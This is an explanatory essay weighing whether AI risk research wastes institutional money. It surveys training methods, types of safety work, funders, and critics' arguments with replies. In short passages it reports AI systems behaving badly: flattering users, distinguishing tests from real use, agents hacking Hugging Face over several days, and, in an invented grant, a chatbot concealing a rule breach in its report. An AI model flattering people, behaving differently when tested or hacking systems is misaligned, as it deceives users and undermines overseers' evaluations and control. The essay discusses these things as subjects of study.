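# Does AI Risk Research Waste Institutional Money?

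## What AI risk work is and who pays for it

AI risk work is research, policy work and training of researchers meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The research, most of it technical, is usually called AI safety research. The harms range from help with building a biological weapon to what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

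AI risk research began about two decades ago with a few philosophers and mathematicians. Foundations, governments, universities and AI companies now all pay for some of it. Some critics think this money is wasted because, they argue, nobody knows how to program intelligence and so nobody can study how to make it safe. But "program" is a misleading word for most of how today's AI systems are made.

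### How developers make present AI systems

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions. A programmer who writes payroll software decides how to calculate overtime and types in the rule. If the software underpays someone, a colleague can look for the faulty line and correct it.

The developers of a chatbot work differently. They write a learning procedure and run it on a very large amount of data. The object that changes as the procedure runs is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number attached, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, and so at first the output is gibberish. For a language model, the procedure then repeats a short loop. It takes a passage of text, has the network assign a probability to every possible next word, compares those probabilities with the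 word that really came next, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

People write that rule. Nobody writes the billions of values that come out of it.

This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding outputs they want and penalising outputs they don't. In mathematics and coding, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward. Engineers then place the finished model inside a larger system of ordinary software, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful content, or tools that let the model browse the web and carry out a task over many steps. Developers call a system with such tools an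 agent.

People design the network's layout, learning rule and rewards, choose its data, and write the surrounding software, but they don't write its abilities. In a network that recognises images, the early layers typically come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, though no engineer specified an edge detector. Likewise, no engineer writes out how a network should translate Portuguese or find a bug in someone's code.

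Nobody programmed the abilities of present AI systems, so a developer can't tell from the source code what a model will do, and there is no faulty line to correct when it misbehaves. Some abilities that appear during training are hard to predict even for people with full information about the set-up. Much of AI safety research exists because of these problems. The critics' premise is therefore literally true of present systems, but the systems work anyway. Whether the premise still supports the critics' conclusion is a separate question.

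### General intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to learn and do nearly any mental task that a person can. A superintelligence is a machine far better than people at nearly every mental task. Neither term has an agreed definition, and the competing definitions differ in substance.

OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that beats most professionals at office work but can't learn an unfamiliar skill without more training might meet that definition, but it would fail a test of whether a machine can learn what a person can. Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on which person it is compared with (an average adult or the best specialist in each field) and on whether exam results count or only success in real jobs.

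The term "superintelligence" is just as loose. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, describes it as AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities across a broad range of tasks. "A broad range" is a much lower bar than "nearly every". In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Bengio and colleagues call this uneven performance "jagged". They avoid both contested terms and write about "general-purpose AI", meaning only a system that can perform a variety of tasks. Such systems plainly exist. Someone who says that AGI is close may mean a different kind of machine from someone who says that nobody has any idea how to build it.

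### The kinds of work

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Its best-known product is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual version, a model produces several answers to the same request, people mark the one they prefer, and further training makes answers like it more likely. But people's approval is only a stand-in for what the developers want. A model rewarded for pleasing people can end up flattering them, even when the flattering answer is false. Alignment researchers look for training methods that avoid this.

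*Interpretability* is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In the image network, for example, a researcher can show it thousands of pictures, record which units respond to wheels and which to windows, and then follow the connections forward to a unit that responds to cars. To check this explanation, the researcher switches off the wheel units and sees whether the network stops recognising cars. The same problem arises in language models, but they are much larger and the concepts are vaguer, and most of their internal computation remains unexplained.

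An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, often run before release. In one kind, the uplift study, researchers give one group an AI model and another only an internet connection, set both the same task, and compare the results. The difference shows how much the model helps. If the task resembles a step towards a biological weapon, a large difference is a warning. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it once was.

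The *abstract theory of intelligent agents* is the part of the field furthest from present systems. It asks how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, however it was built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, did much of this work. One problem it studied was how a reasoner should judge mathematical claims it hasn't had time to check, such as the claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. Ordinary probability theory requires a probability of 0 or 1 for that claim, because the answer follows from the definition of pi, but one in ten seems a sensible estimate until someone does the calculation. In 2016 MIRI's researchers published a solution that treats such estimates as prices in a betting market. Roughly, the prices must not allow any trading strategy that a computer could run in reasonable time to make unlimited profit while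 risking only a limited loss. The result doesn't describe any particular AI system, and the researchers didn't intend it to.

*Policy research* studies which rules companies and governments should adopt. A typical subject is the if-then commitment, which requires a developer to take a stated precaution before going further if a model proves able to do something dangerous. Someone has to work out which abilities should trigger the precaution, how to measure them, and who checks. Twelve companies published or updated documents based on this idea in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

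*Training of researchers*, which funders call field-building, brings new people into AI risk work. It usually takes the form of a fellowship such as MATS, where a newcomer does a research project under an experienced mentor. Coefficient Giving, the largest foundation in the field, describes a more unusual example in its update *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It made a grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to take up AI safety.

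### Severe future harm and present harm

Other researchers study harms that AI systems already cause in ordinary use, such as a hiring tool ranking women below equally qualified men, a model revealing someone's personal details, or a company training on copyrighted books without permission. They often belong to different institutions from the people who study loss of control, and the two groups have at times competed for attention. Here, work on bias, privacy and copyright counts as AI risk work only if it also bears on severe harm from advanced systems.

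The two bodies of work are separated partly by whether the danger grows as AI systems become more capable, and only partly by whether the harm lies in the future. The first edition of Bengio and colleagues' report, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The second, in 2026, leaves these out to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, but it keeps fraud, sexual images made without consent, and cyberattacks, all of which are happening now.

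Work on AI's present harms and work on its catastrophic risks share methods. When developers clean the data for a new model, the same filtering step can remove private information, copyrighted text and instructions for making a pathogen. An interpretability tool that shows why a model refused a loan application might also show why it gave a deceptive answer. A single incident can also concern both kinds of work. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The hack was a present harm to a company and also the kind of event that people who worry about loss of control had been warning about. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety laboratory Redwood Research, helped to investigate it.

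Anyone who adds up spending on AI risk work has to decide whether to count all, some or none of the cost of a filter that serves both purposes, and that decision can change the total a great deal.

### Who pays

Foundations and individual donors pay mainly for independent organisations, some of which would not otherwise exist. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, supports Redwood Research; Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress; and Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Its grants cover computing power for experiments and salaries high enough to compete for staff. More money may come from the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic, who say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. It is unclear how much of that will go to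 AI risk work, because causes such as global health and animal welfare also hope to receive some of it.

Governments pay for public institutes and research grants. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and provided the secretariat for the report by Bengio and colleagues. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a grant programme for safe machine learning. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists this programme alongside private foundations in its tally for 2024. A private foundation supplied part of the programme's money, so not all of it was government funding.

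Universities contribute professors' time, places for doctoral students, offices and equipment. Much of the money for specific projects comes from elsewhere, and a university centre for AI safety may depend on a foundation for most of its budget. The universities' own share is therefore the hardest of the four to measure.

AI companies employ their own safety researchers and give them computing power. They do much of the alignment training and testing of their own products, and some of this work is hardly possible elsewhere because outsiders have little or no access to models that a company uses only internally. Companies also occasionally fund outsiders. The same 2024 tally includes a set of OpenAI grants to external alignment researchers.

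The field has grown substantially since 2017. In February of that year the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, forecast that the field would spend about $9 million that year. The largest research group at the time, at MIRI, had seven research fellows. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year.

Dividing the second number by the first would not give a growth rate, because the two measure different things. The forecast covered the whole field, but defined it narrowly as only those organisations working explicitly against existential risk from superintelligence, and its author called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". (The same post, also available as AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), gives a somewhat higher total elsewhere.) The later number comes from a single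 funder, which puts computer security and field-building under the same heading. It is also a total of grants promised, some of which will be paid over two or three years, whereas the 2017 author tried to count money in the year people did the work.

The field has become much larger, but some of the increase in spending reflects higher prices for the same labour. CEA noted this in 2017, when several leading researchers had just left non-profits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By CEA's method, a researcher who moved from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI became about ten times as expensive, possibly without doing any more research.

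## The argument that the money is wasted

Paying ten times as much for the same researcher is waste of an ordinary kind, and a funder can cure it by bargaining harder. Some critics of AI risk work have a deeper complaint, which would hold even if the researchers worked for very little:

1. Nobody has a method for building general intelligence.
2. Without such a method, nobody can study how to make a general intelligence safe.
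3. So research on making it safe is useless.
4. The money would otherwise have done something useful.

Therefore foundations, governments and companies should stop paying for this research, or cut it sharply.

This argument is a composite, and each of the critics below holds only part of it. The third line is a conclusion from the first two, but it also depends on the assumption that AI safety research yields no other knowledge worth its cost. Even if nobody can yet study how to make a general intelligence safe, researchers who try might still learn something useful, such as how to stop an existing chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen.

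How much a critic must show to support the fourth premise depends on the third. A funder wastes a dollar on AI risk work if it does less good there than it would have done in whatever use it would otherwise have gone to. If the research is useless, almost any other use would do more good. If the research does a little good, the critic has to show that the alternative would do more, which takes evidence about both.

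The conclusion also does not distinguish between "stop" and "cut sharply". A field's best ideas usually get funded first, so *v* falls as spending rises. A critic can therefore think that the first few million dollars are well spent and the rest wasted.

### Which premises each critic needs

The first premise appears almost word for word in *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q how will AGI be built*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The post discusses an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, would not share his ideas about how to build such a machine. According to the post, "no one has presented a theory of how to get to intelligent computers". This is a reason to doubt the industry's promises, but it is a reason to stop funding safety research only when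 combined with the second premise.

A user called fergusq supplied the second premise on the same forum on 9 January 2026, in reply to *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, which the philosopher Richard Chappell had posted the day before. Chappell argued that people should give superintelligence at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that such a risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. Fergusq objected that the chance in any one decade is far below 1%, and added, "Because the AGI technology does not exist, we cannot research it." In fergusq's view, most AI safety research goes into sidetracks with no measurable effect on the risk, and governments could only ban AI research altogether because they don't know what kind of technology to regulate.

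fergusq's argument needs the first two premises, and fergusq accepts the third for most of the research. The fourth is left implicit, since fergusq advises effective altruists against choosing AI risk as a cause but doesn't ask foundations or governments to stop funding it. fergusq adds that the field isn't neglected, because companies, universities and some governments already take the risk seriously. But the number of people already working on the problem doesn't matter if nobody can research it.

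Chappell defended his probability but said he didn't know enough about AI safety research to judge the second objection. Another commenter, David Mathers, responded to that objection with an argument he didn't fully endorse. He suggested that anyone who admits a small chance that present progress leads towards general intelligence should be less sure that present safety work is irrelevant. fergusq replied that the objection about research would hold even if Chappell's 1% were right.

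That is doubtful, because the two objections aren't independent. If general intelligence arrives within ten years, it will more likely than not have grown out of something like today's methods, since ten years is a short time to invent a replacement and build it at scale. Research on today's systems is most likely to be useful in those cases. Someone who grants the 1% has therefore also granted that the second premise might fail in the cases that matter most.

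Yarrow Bouchard, who helped run a university effective altruism group for a few years, thinks a dangerous general intelligence is highly unlikely within the next decade. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), she lists six problems, including continual learning and learning from video, on which she says language models have made no progress. In *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* (2026), she still supports spending some money, though "probably no more than low millions to start with". She gives no period for that sum, but $5 million would be 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit in 2026.

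Bouchard would also fund different research. Researchers with relevant credentials, ideally academics, would start from scratch and ask which technologies, if any, are likely to lead to general intelligence, whether anyone can predict when, and whether the result would be dangerous. They would be free to accept or reject the usual beliefs of AI safety advocates, and they would publish in peer-reviewed journals, which she complains the field lacks. Funding would stay low unless evidence of danger accumulated. She would model this work on projects that look for a threat before anyone tries to stop it, such as NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope planned for 2027 that will search for dangerous asteroids.

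Her best point is that "just in case" isn't enough to justify funding a particular project. Suppose someone asks for $100,000 to study how the *Tao Te Ching*, the ancient Chinese text, could reduce the risk from AI. Even though the world might be at stake, the funder also needs a reason to think this project would help. The same applies to every other project in the field. Chappell could agree, since he says that what form the response should take is open to debate.

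Bouchard needs a strong form of the first premise, that nobody knows even in broad outline how general intelligence will be built. She needs the second only for work that tries to reduce the danger, which she compares to trying in the 1890s to prevent accidents with bombs that nobody had yet invented. She rejects the third for research into whether the danger is real. On the fourth, she thinks the money will buy far more safety later, but she doesn't name a better cause for it.

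Bouchard's programme may allow more of the existing research than she intends. Astronomers can observe actual asteroids, but researchers asking whether a general intelligence would have human-like goals have nothing closer to study than present AI models. Experiments on them will be informative if general intelligence develops from such models, and much less so if it doesn't. Bouchard doubts that it will, but her researchers are supposed to start without assumptions, so they couldn't rule out the experiments in advance. They might still insist that different people run them and outside referees review them.

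Dylan Evans (2015) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Great AI Swindle*, an essay for the website Edge, which had asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. He argues that other risks this century are more pressing and more probable, and that several new organisations "divert philanthropy away from more deserving causes", though he doesn't deny that superintelligent machines could endanger humanity. He calls the reasoning behind the donations Pascal's mugging, in which a huge imagined reward makes up for a tiny probability. He also accuses some of the people who worry about AI of vanity and of making a good living from it.

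None of this depends on whether anyone has a method for building general intelligence. Evans needs only the fourth premise, but in its demanding form, with *w* greater than *v*. His evidence for this is thin. He doesn't say which causes are more deserving or estimate what a dollar does for them. He does report that GiveWell, a careful evaluator that rates charities by their cost-effectiveness, refused to endorse any of the new organisations. The accusations of vanity and greed are a reason to check the researchers' own claims of success, but a vain researcher can still do useful work. Evans mocked the idea of spending "a few million dollars", roughly the sum that Bouchard would now accept.

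### Where the objections sit in Yampolskiy's taxonomy

Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts more than thirty objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and he compares people who deny the risk to people who deny climate change, so his survey is useful for finding the objections, but his assessment of them is partisan.

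Three of his headings cover most of the numbered argument. "Too Far" is the objection that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away, so spending on it now is a waste. "No Obvious Path" is the objection that nobody can see how to get from present AI to general intelligence, and that current methods may not scale. This is close to the first premise, and the arguments from fergusq and Bouchard both belong under this heading. "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" is the objection that researchers can't do the work without a superintelligent AI to experiment on. It is narrower than the second premise, because someone might know how to build a machine before having one to test. Evans's argument falls under a fourth heading, "Something Else is More Important".

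Yampolskiy answers the "Too Far" objection by saying that superintelligence might come early, and that safety might take even longer to achieve than superintelligence. He answers "No Obvious Path" similarly, saying that the field needs all the time it can get. Both are fair replies to a critic who thinks there is no hurry, but they don't answer one who holds the second premise, because extra time doesn't help people who can't make progress.

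So his case rests on the weakest of the three replies, the one to "AI Safety Can't be Done Today". He points to the field's many publications, including his own. But the critic already knows that the papers exist, and thinks the money was wasted on them. A good reply would have to name a result and show that it lowers the risk.

### Four different charges

People who say that the money is wasted may be making any of four accusations.

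| Charge | What it says about a grant | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | It neither lowers the risk nor yields other knowledge worth its cost (*v* is about zero) | One result that is worth the money, for any reason |
| Premature | The same money would achieve much more later | A reason why later work needs this work first, or why later may be too late |
| Diverted | It takes money, staff or computing power from something better (*v* < *w*) | A counterfactual use that does less good |
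| Harmful | It makes a disaster more likely or more severe (*v* < 0) | A fault in the supposed chain of causes |

Research that is unproductive today may be fruitful in twenty years, so premature work is easy to mistake for useless work. *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a page on a personal wiki, treats the claim that safety work is unproductive until there are advanced systems to test as one form of the opportunity-cost argument, which says that some other problem deserves the effort more. The page calls the opportunity-cost argument the only one on the list that isn't "totally weak". It also notes that every objection can be restated as a claim about opportunity cost, because anyone who thinks AI safety is not a top priority thinks something else is. The argument is therefore distinct only if the person making it grants that AI safety matters to some extent. Evans grants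 that it matters a little, and fergusq grants almost nothing.

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give the most carefully developed argument that AI risk research is harmful. They imagine someone watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a better grip will let her climb higher before she falls, and a fall from higher up may kill her.

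Applied to AI, the argument has four premises. A safety failure, defined as an event directly responsible for 10,000 deaths or more, will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is at the first failure, the worse the expected outcome. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI can be expected to be more powerful when that failure happens. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. On these premises, safety measures are "not merely pointless or useless, but actively dangerous".

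Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty premise. An optimist can deny that failure is certain. Others can try to limit the damage so that a later failure isn't necessarily worse, or point to what people gain and learn before and after the first failure. The three philosophers doubt all these replies, partly because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. But the argument relies heavily on failure being certain. If safety work has a fair chance of preventing the disaster altogether, the calculation can favor doing it.

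The climber argument doesn't depend on any of the four premises of the waste argument, and it conflicts with the third. Chalk that didn't improve the climber's grip wouldn't take her any higher, so a critic can't call a safety technique both useless and dangerous in this way. Other harms could occur even if the research fails. The wiki list mentions that campaigning for AI safety might draw people into making AI more capable, or worsen a race between developers.

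### Three invented grants

Imagine that a foundation makes three grants of $300,000 each. The first pays two mathematicians to try to prove something about idealised agents, for example that an agent uncertain about what its operators want will, under stated conditions, let them switch it off. They don't need a method for building general intelligence, because the theorem would hold for any agent that fits the definitions, so the second premise is false of their work. A better objection is that real machines may never fit the definitions, in which case the proof has value only as mathematics. The charge that the work is premature is also strong, since mathematicians who knew the eventual design could choose assumptions to match it. The charge of diversion depends on what the two mathematicians would otherwise have worked on and how the money would otherwise have been spent.

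The second grant pays for a test of whether a current chatbot deceives people. Researchers give it a task and a rule, arrange the task so that breaking the rule earns a better score, and check whether the chatbot's later report discloses the breach. The first premise doesn't count against this grant, because the chatbot already exists and people rely on it. Unless the test is badly designed, its result has some value for them and for the developer, even if general intelligence turns out to be built in an entirely different way. fergusq could still call the test a sidetrack from work on superintelligence. Waiting wouldn't help the chatbot's current users, so the objection that the test is premature could only apply to what it teaches about later systems. The grant is harder to defend if the developer would have run the same test at its own expense. Cappelen and colleagues' argument also starts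 to apply if a good result persuades customers to trust the chatbot with more important work.

The third grant is a fellowship for policy staff, and whether the money is wasted depends on what the fellows do. Suppose they draft an international treaty against superintelligence. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to a call for such a treaty, has the subtitle "You can’t ban something that doesn’t exist." Taken literally, that is wrong, because many countries forbid human reproductive cloning, though nobody is known to have cloned a person. But biologists had already cloned a sheep and could describe the procedure, so legislators knew what to forbid. If the first premise is right, the fellows wouldn't know what to forbid. They might write a ban that misses the dangerous method when it appears, or one so broad that it stops harmless research.

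If the fellows instead write rules that require developers to report serious incidents with existing models, the first premise hardly matters. The fellowship could still divert able people from work where they would have done more good, such as public health, and the foundation's $300,000 wouldn't include that loss.

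## Whether anyone knows how to build general intelligence

The argument that the money is wasted starts from the premise that nobody knows how to build general intelligence. People who say this may mean that nobody has a theory of what intelligence is and how it works. They may mean that nobody has a blueprint that would let a programmer write a general intelligence line by line. Or they may mean that nobody has a procedure, a set of steps that would produce one even if nobody understood the result.

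The missing procedure is the complaint that counts. If somebody has a procedure, the machine can arrive without a theory or a blueprint.

### Results without a theory

Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory or a design. Animals varied, some left more offspring than others, and after hundreds of millions of years some of their descendants could reason abstractly. Nobody fully understands the brains this process produced.

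Machine learning has done something similar on a smaller scale. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a neural network to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection used to test image recognition. The network did far better than earlier programs, although the researchers wrote no rules for telling a leopard from a jaguar. They did choose a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors to every part of a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a whisker looks like in each corner. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, calls such a built-in leaning an inductive bias and credits it with the early success on ImageNet.

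People can also have the means to build something without knowing it. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, ImageNet from 2009, and the necessary graphics chips were already on sale in shops. Anyone could have combined them in 2011, but few people expected the combination to work so well. A critic who says in 2026 that nobody knows how to build general intelligence is probably right, but that doesn't rule out that somebody already has the means.

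Neither case proves that general intelligence is within reach. ImageNet is one narrow task. Evolution took a planet full of animals and more time than any company has, and it may also have depended on luck. Even if intelligence rarely evolves, anyone asking how likely it was to evolve must live on a planet where it did.

### Deutsch's missing theory

The physicist David Deutsch makes the best case that a theory has to come first. In his essay *Creative blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he first argues that general intelligence must be possible. Under the known laws of physics, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate anything a physical object does, to any level of detail. A brain is a physical object, so some program must be able to do what a brain does.

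Yet Deutsch thought that the field had made no progress in sixty years, and that nobody in 2012 could program a general intelligence any better than Alan Turing could have. He argues that the obstacle is philosophical. People are distinguished by their ability to create new explanations, such as that apples fall because space-time is curved. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people do this by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses, rather than by deriving explanations from experience. Programmers can't specify a new explanation in advance, as they can the output of payroll software, because nobody has thought of it yet. Without a detailed theory of conjecture and criticism, in Deutsch's view, they can't even guess what their program would have to do.

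He says it is futile to treat a general intelligence as a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, and compares this approach with trying to cure infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours. His description fits the training of today's chatbots rather well. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk he gave in Cambridge, reports that he also said general intelligence is inevitable but not imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress towards it.

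Medicine is an awkward comparison for him. Edward Jenner successfully vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796 without a correct theory of why it worked, long before doctors accepted that germs cause disease.

Evolution is also a problem for Deutsch's argument. He points out that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes that a single idea may stand between researchers and success, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. But if he is right, blind variation and selection found that idea without using Popper's philosophy. Deutsch could fairly answer that evolution had far longer to search than any laboratory has, but his argument would then be about how long the search will take and how much luck it needs.

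His view can still be tested, because it implies that models trained on rewards will fail to create new explanations. High exam scores don't refute it, because the examiners already know the answers.

### Attempts to prove that no procedure exists

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than Deutsch. They argue that no procedure for building general intelligence can exist, at least with existing mathematics.

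Landgrebe and Smith argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that a machine with general intelligence would have to master human dialogue in its full generality. In their view, programmers have no explicit mathematical model of dialogue to start from, and the models that machine learning produces work for translation but "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue". Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) widened the argument to the whole brain and nervous system, and its second edition (2025) applied the argument to large language models such as ChatGPT.

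*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) sets out the book's reasoning as follows. The human brain is a complex system. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, so nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

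A complex system, in the technical sense used here, is one whose behaviour depends on more than the last step or two of its history. It is also non-ergodic, so averages taken over its past behaviour lose information about what it will do. Dice are easy to model because you can estimate the odds of the next throw from a million old ones. In a conversation, each remark changes what the next one can mean, and the speakers' intentions shift as they go. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that conversations have no fixed distribution from which anyone could draw adequate training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the argument and stresses that it doesn't depend on computing speed or hardware, so bigger data centres wouldn't help.

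Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, finds two large gaps in this argument. One is that the book shows at most that complex systems don't fit any *known* type of mathematical model, which is a fact about today's mathematics. Smith comes close to conceding this, because he leaves open the possibility of a very unlikely revolution in mathematics. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the* (2022) quotes him as saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe are "not holding our breath".

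The other gap in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is its demand for perfection. They say that a machine that replaces people in complex natural surroundings can't get by with inexact predictions, and that a self-driving car would need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough for most purposes, even if some of its accidents were of a new kind. A machine also doesn't have to copy the brain to match what the brain achieves. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the inner workings, from simulation, which only has to give the same outputs. A chess program beats grandmasters without any model of a grandmaster's nervous system. People also differ in intelligence, so there is no single human level to match, and a machine would only have to get somewhere within the human range.

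The argument's point about history also looks weaker now than it did in 2019. A language model bases each word on many thousands of earlier words, so it can handle dependence on more than the last step or two. The claim that no adequate training data can exist for open-ended conversation is harder to dismiss, because no number of good conversations would meet the standard of "full generality". For the same reason, the claim is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do in practice.

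If Landgrebe and Smith were right, a machine with general intelligence would never exist, and research aimed specifically at it would be useless for that reason alone. Critics of AI risk work wouldn't need the premise that nobody can study the safety of an unknown machine.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove formally that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, but argue that finding the right program would take an impossible amount of time, so any system built in the short run is at best a "decoy".

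The proof concerns an idealised engineer who has a machine for drawing samples of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than some set length, that picks an acceptable behaviour slightly more often than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of acceptable ones in situation *s*, and *n* measures the size of the problem. If 5 of 100 behaviours are acceptable, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as the problem grows, but not too fast. This is a very weak requirement for human-like behaviour, so a proof that no engineer can meet it would be remarkable.

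Van Rooij and colleagues' proof connects this task to a puzzle that computer scientists already know to be intractable. In the puzzle, someone receives a source of bit strings, each with a 0 or a 1 attached, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts the attached bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to say which. Suppose the engineer had a learning method that worked on any source of samples. She could run it on the puzzle and test the resulting program on new samples. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would exist, and otherwise it wouldn't. She would have solved an intractable puzzle, so no such learning method can exist.

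Guerzhoy replies that the proof rules out a method that learns from every source of samples a computer could efficiently generate, while an engineer who wants human-like AI needs a method that learns from one source, human behaviour, which is highly structured. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, for example, and people who write sentences mostly follow grammar. In effect, van Rooij and colleagues use the same letter for an arbitrary distribution and for the distribution of human behaviour, but prove their theorem about the arbitrary one.

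Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human-like cognition" with "recognising the images in ImageNet". Every step of the proof still holds, so image recognition on ImageNet should also be intractable, but it isn't. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

A defender might try to repair the proof by saying that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones that nobody could learn from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy doubts this, because human working memory is small. People write down the intermediate steps of anything complicated, and learning may become much easier if the training data include those steps. If the data leave them out, the problem can become unfair. For example, neither a machine nor another person could predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key.

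Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. The theorem doesn't establish whether human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it is.

Evolution makes every intractability proof of this kind harder to believe. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory* (Guerzhoy, 2026) considers someone who thinks that people are physical systems and that no physical process can produce human-level language in a reasonable time. That person has to explain how people came to exist. Perhaps an absurdly unlikely event happened on Earth, or perhaps P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, including those that seem intractable. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy would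 sooner doubt P ≠ NP than accept the absurdly unlikely event.

### Doubts about language models

Most critics don't claim to have a proof. Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts sceptical arguments by the limit they invoke: that no computer could do the task, that the task would take too long, that a language model couldn't represent the solution, that the task isn't a computation at all, or that a model couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data. A surprising number of these arguments are about learning, even when they seem to be about a more fundamental limit.

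Yann LeCun, who helped to invent the convolutional network, argued in 2022 that human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system predict, for example, what will happen if someone pushes a cup off a table. He said language models don't have one. Guerzhoy points out that a large enough network could in principle represent a world model, so the dispute is about whether it can learn one from text. In September 2026, the magazine Alliancy quoted LeCun still calling language models "not a viable path" in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

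LeCun objects to one approach but proposes another in his 2022 paper, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, so his objection is weak evidence that nobody has any idea how to proceed.

In his autumn 2025 essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine a scientist at a bioethics conference who lectures for an hour on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The audience would interrupt to ask why anyone thinks dinosaurs are coming back. Newport says people who worry about superintelligence skip the equivalent question about superintelligence, or answer it by saying that an AI slightly smarter than people will build a smarter one, and so on. He calls this a sleight of hand because, he argues, nobody knows how to make present systems powerful enough to take the first step. He wrote that the best coding models at the time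 struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations.

A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments that a talk about fences would make sense if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, and even the sceptics among them expected it to take fifteen years instead of five. The commenter added that human brains do things far beyond language models, using algorithms that someone could discover. Twenty years is enough time to develop several new approaches to AI, and people routinely plan that far ahead for pensions and bridges.

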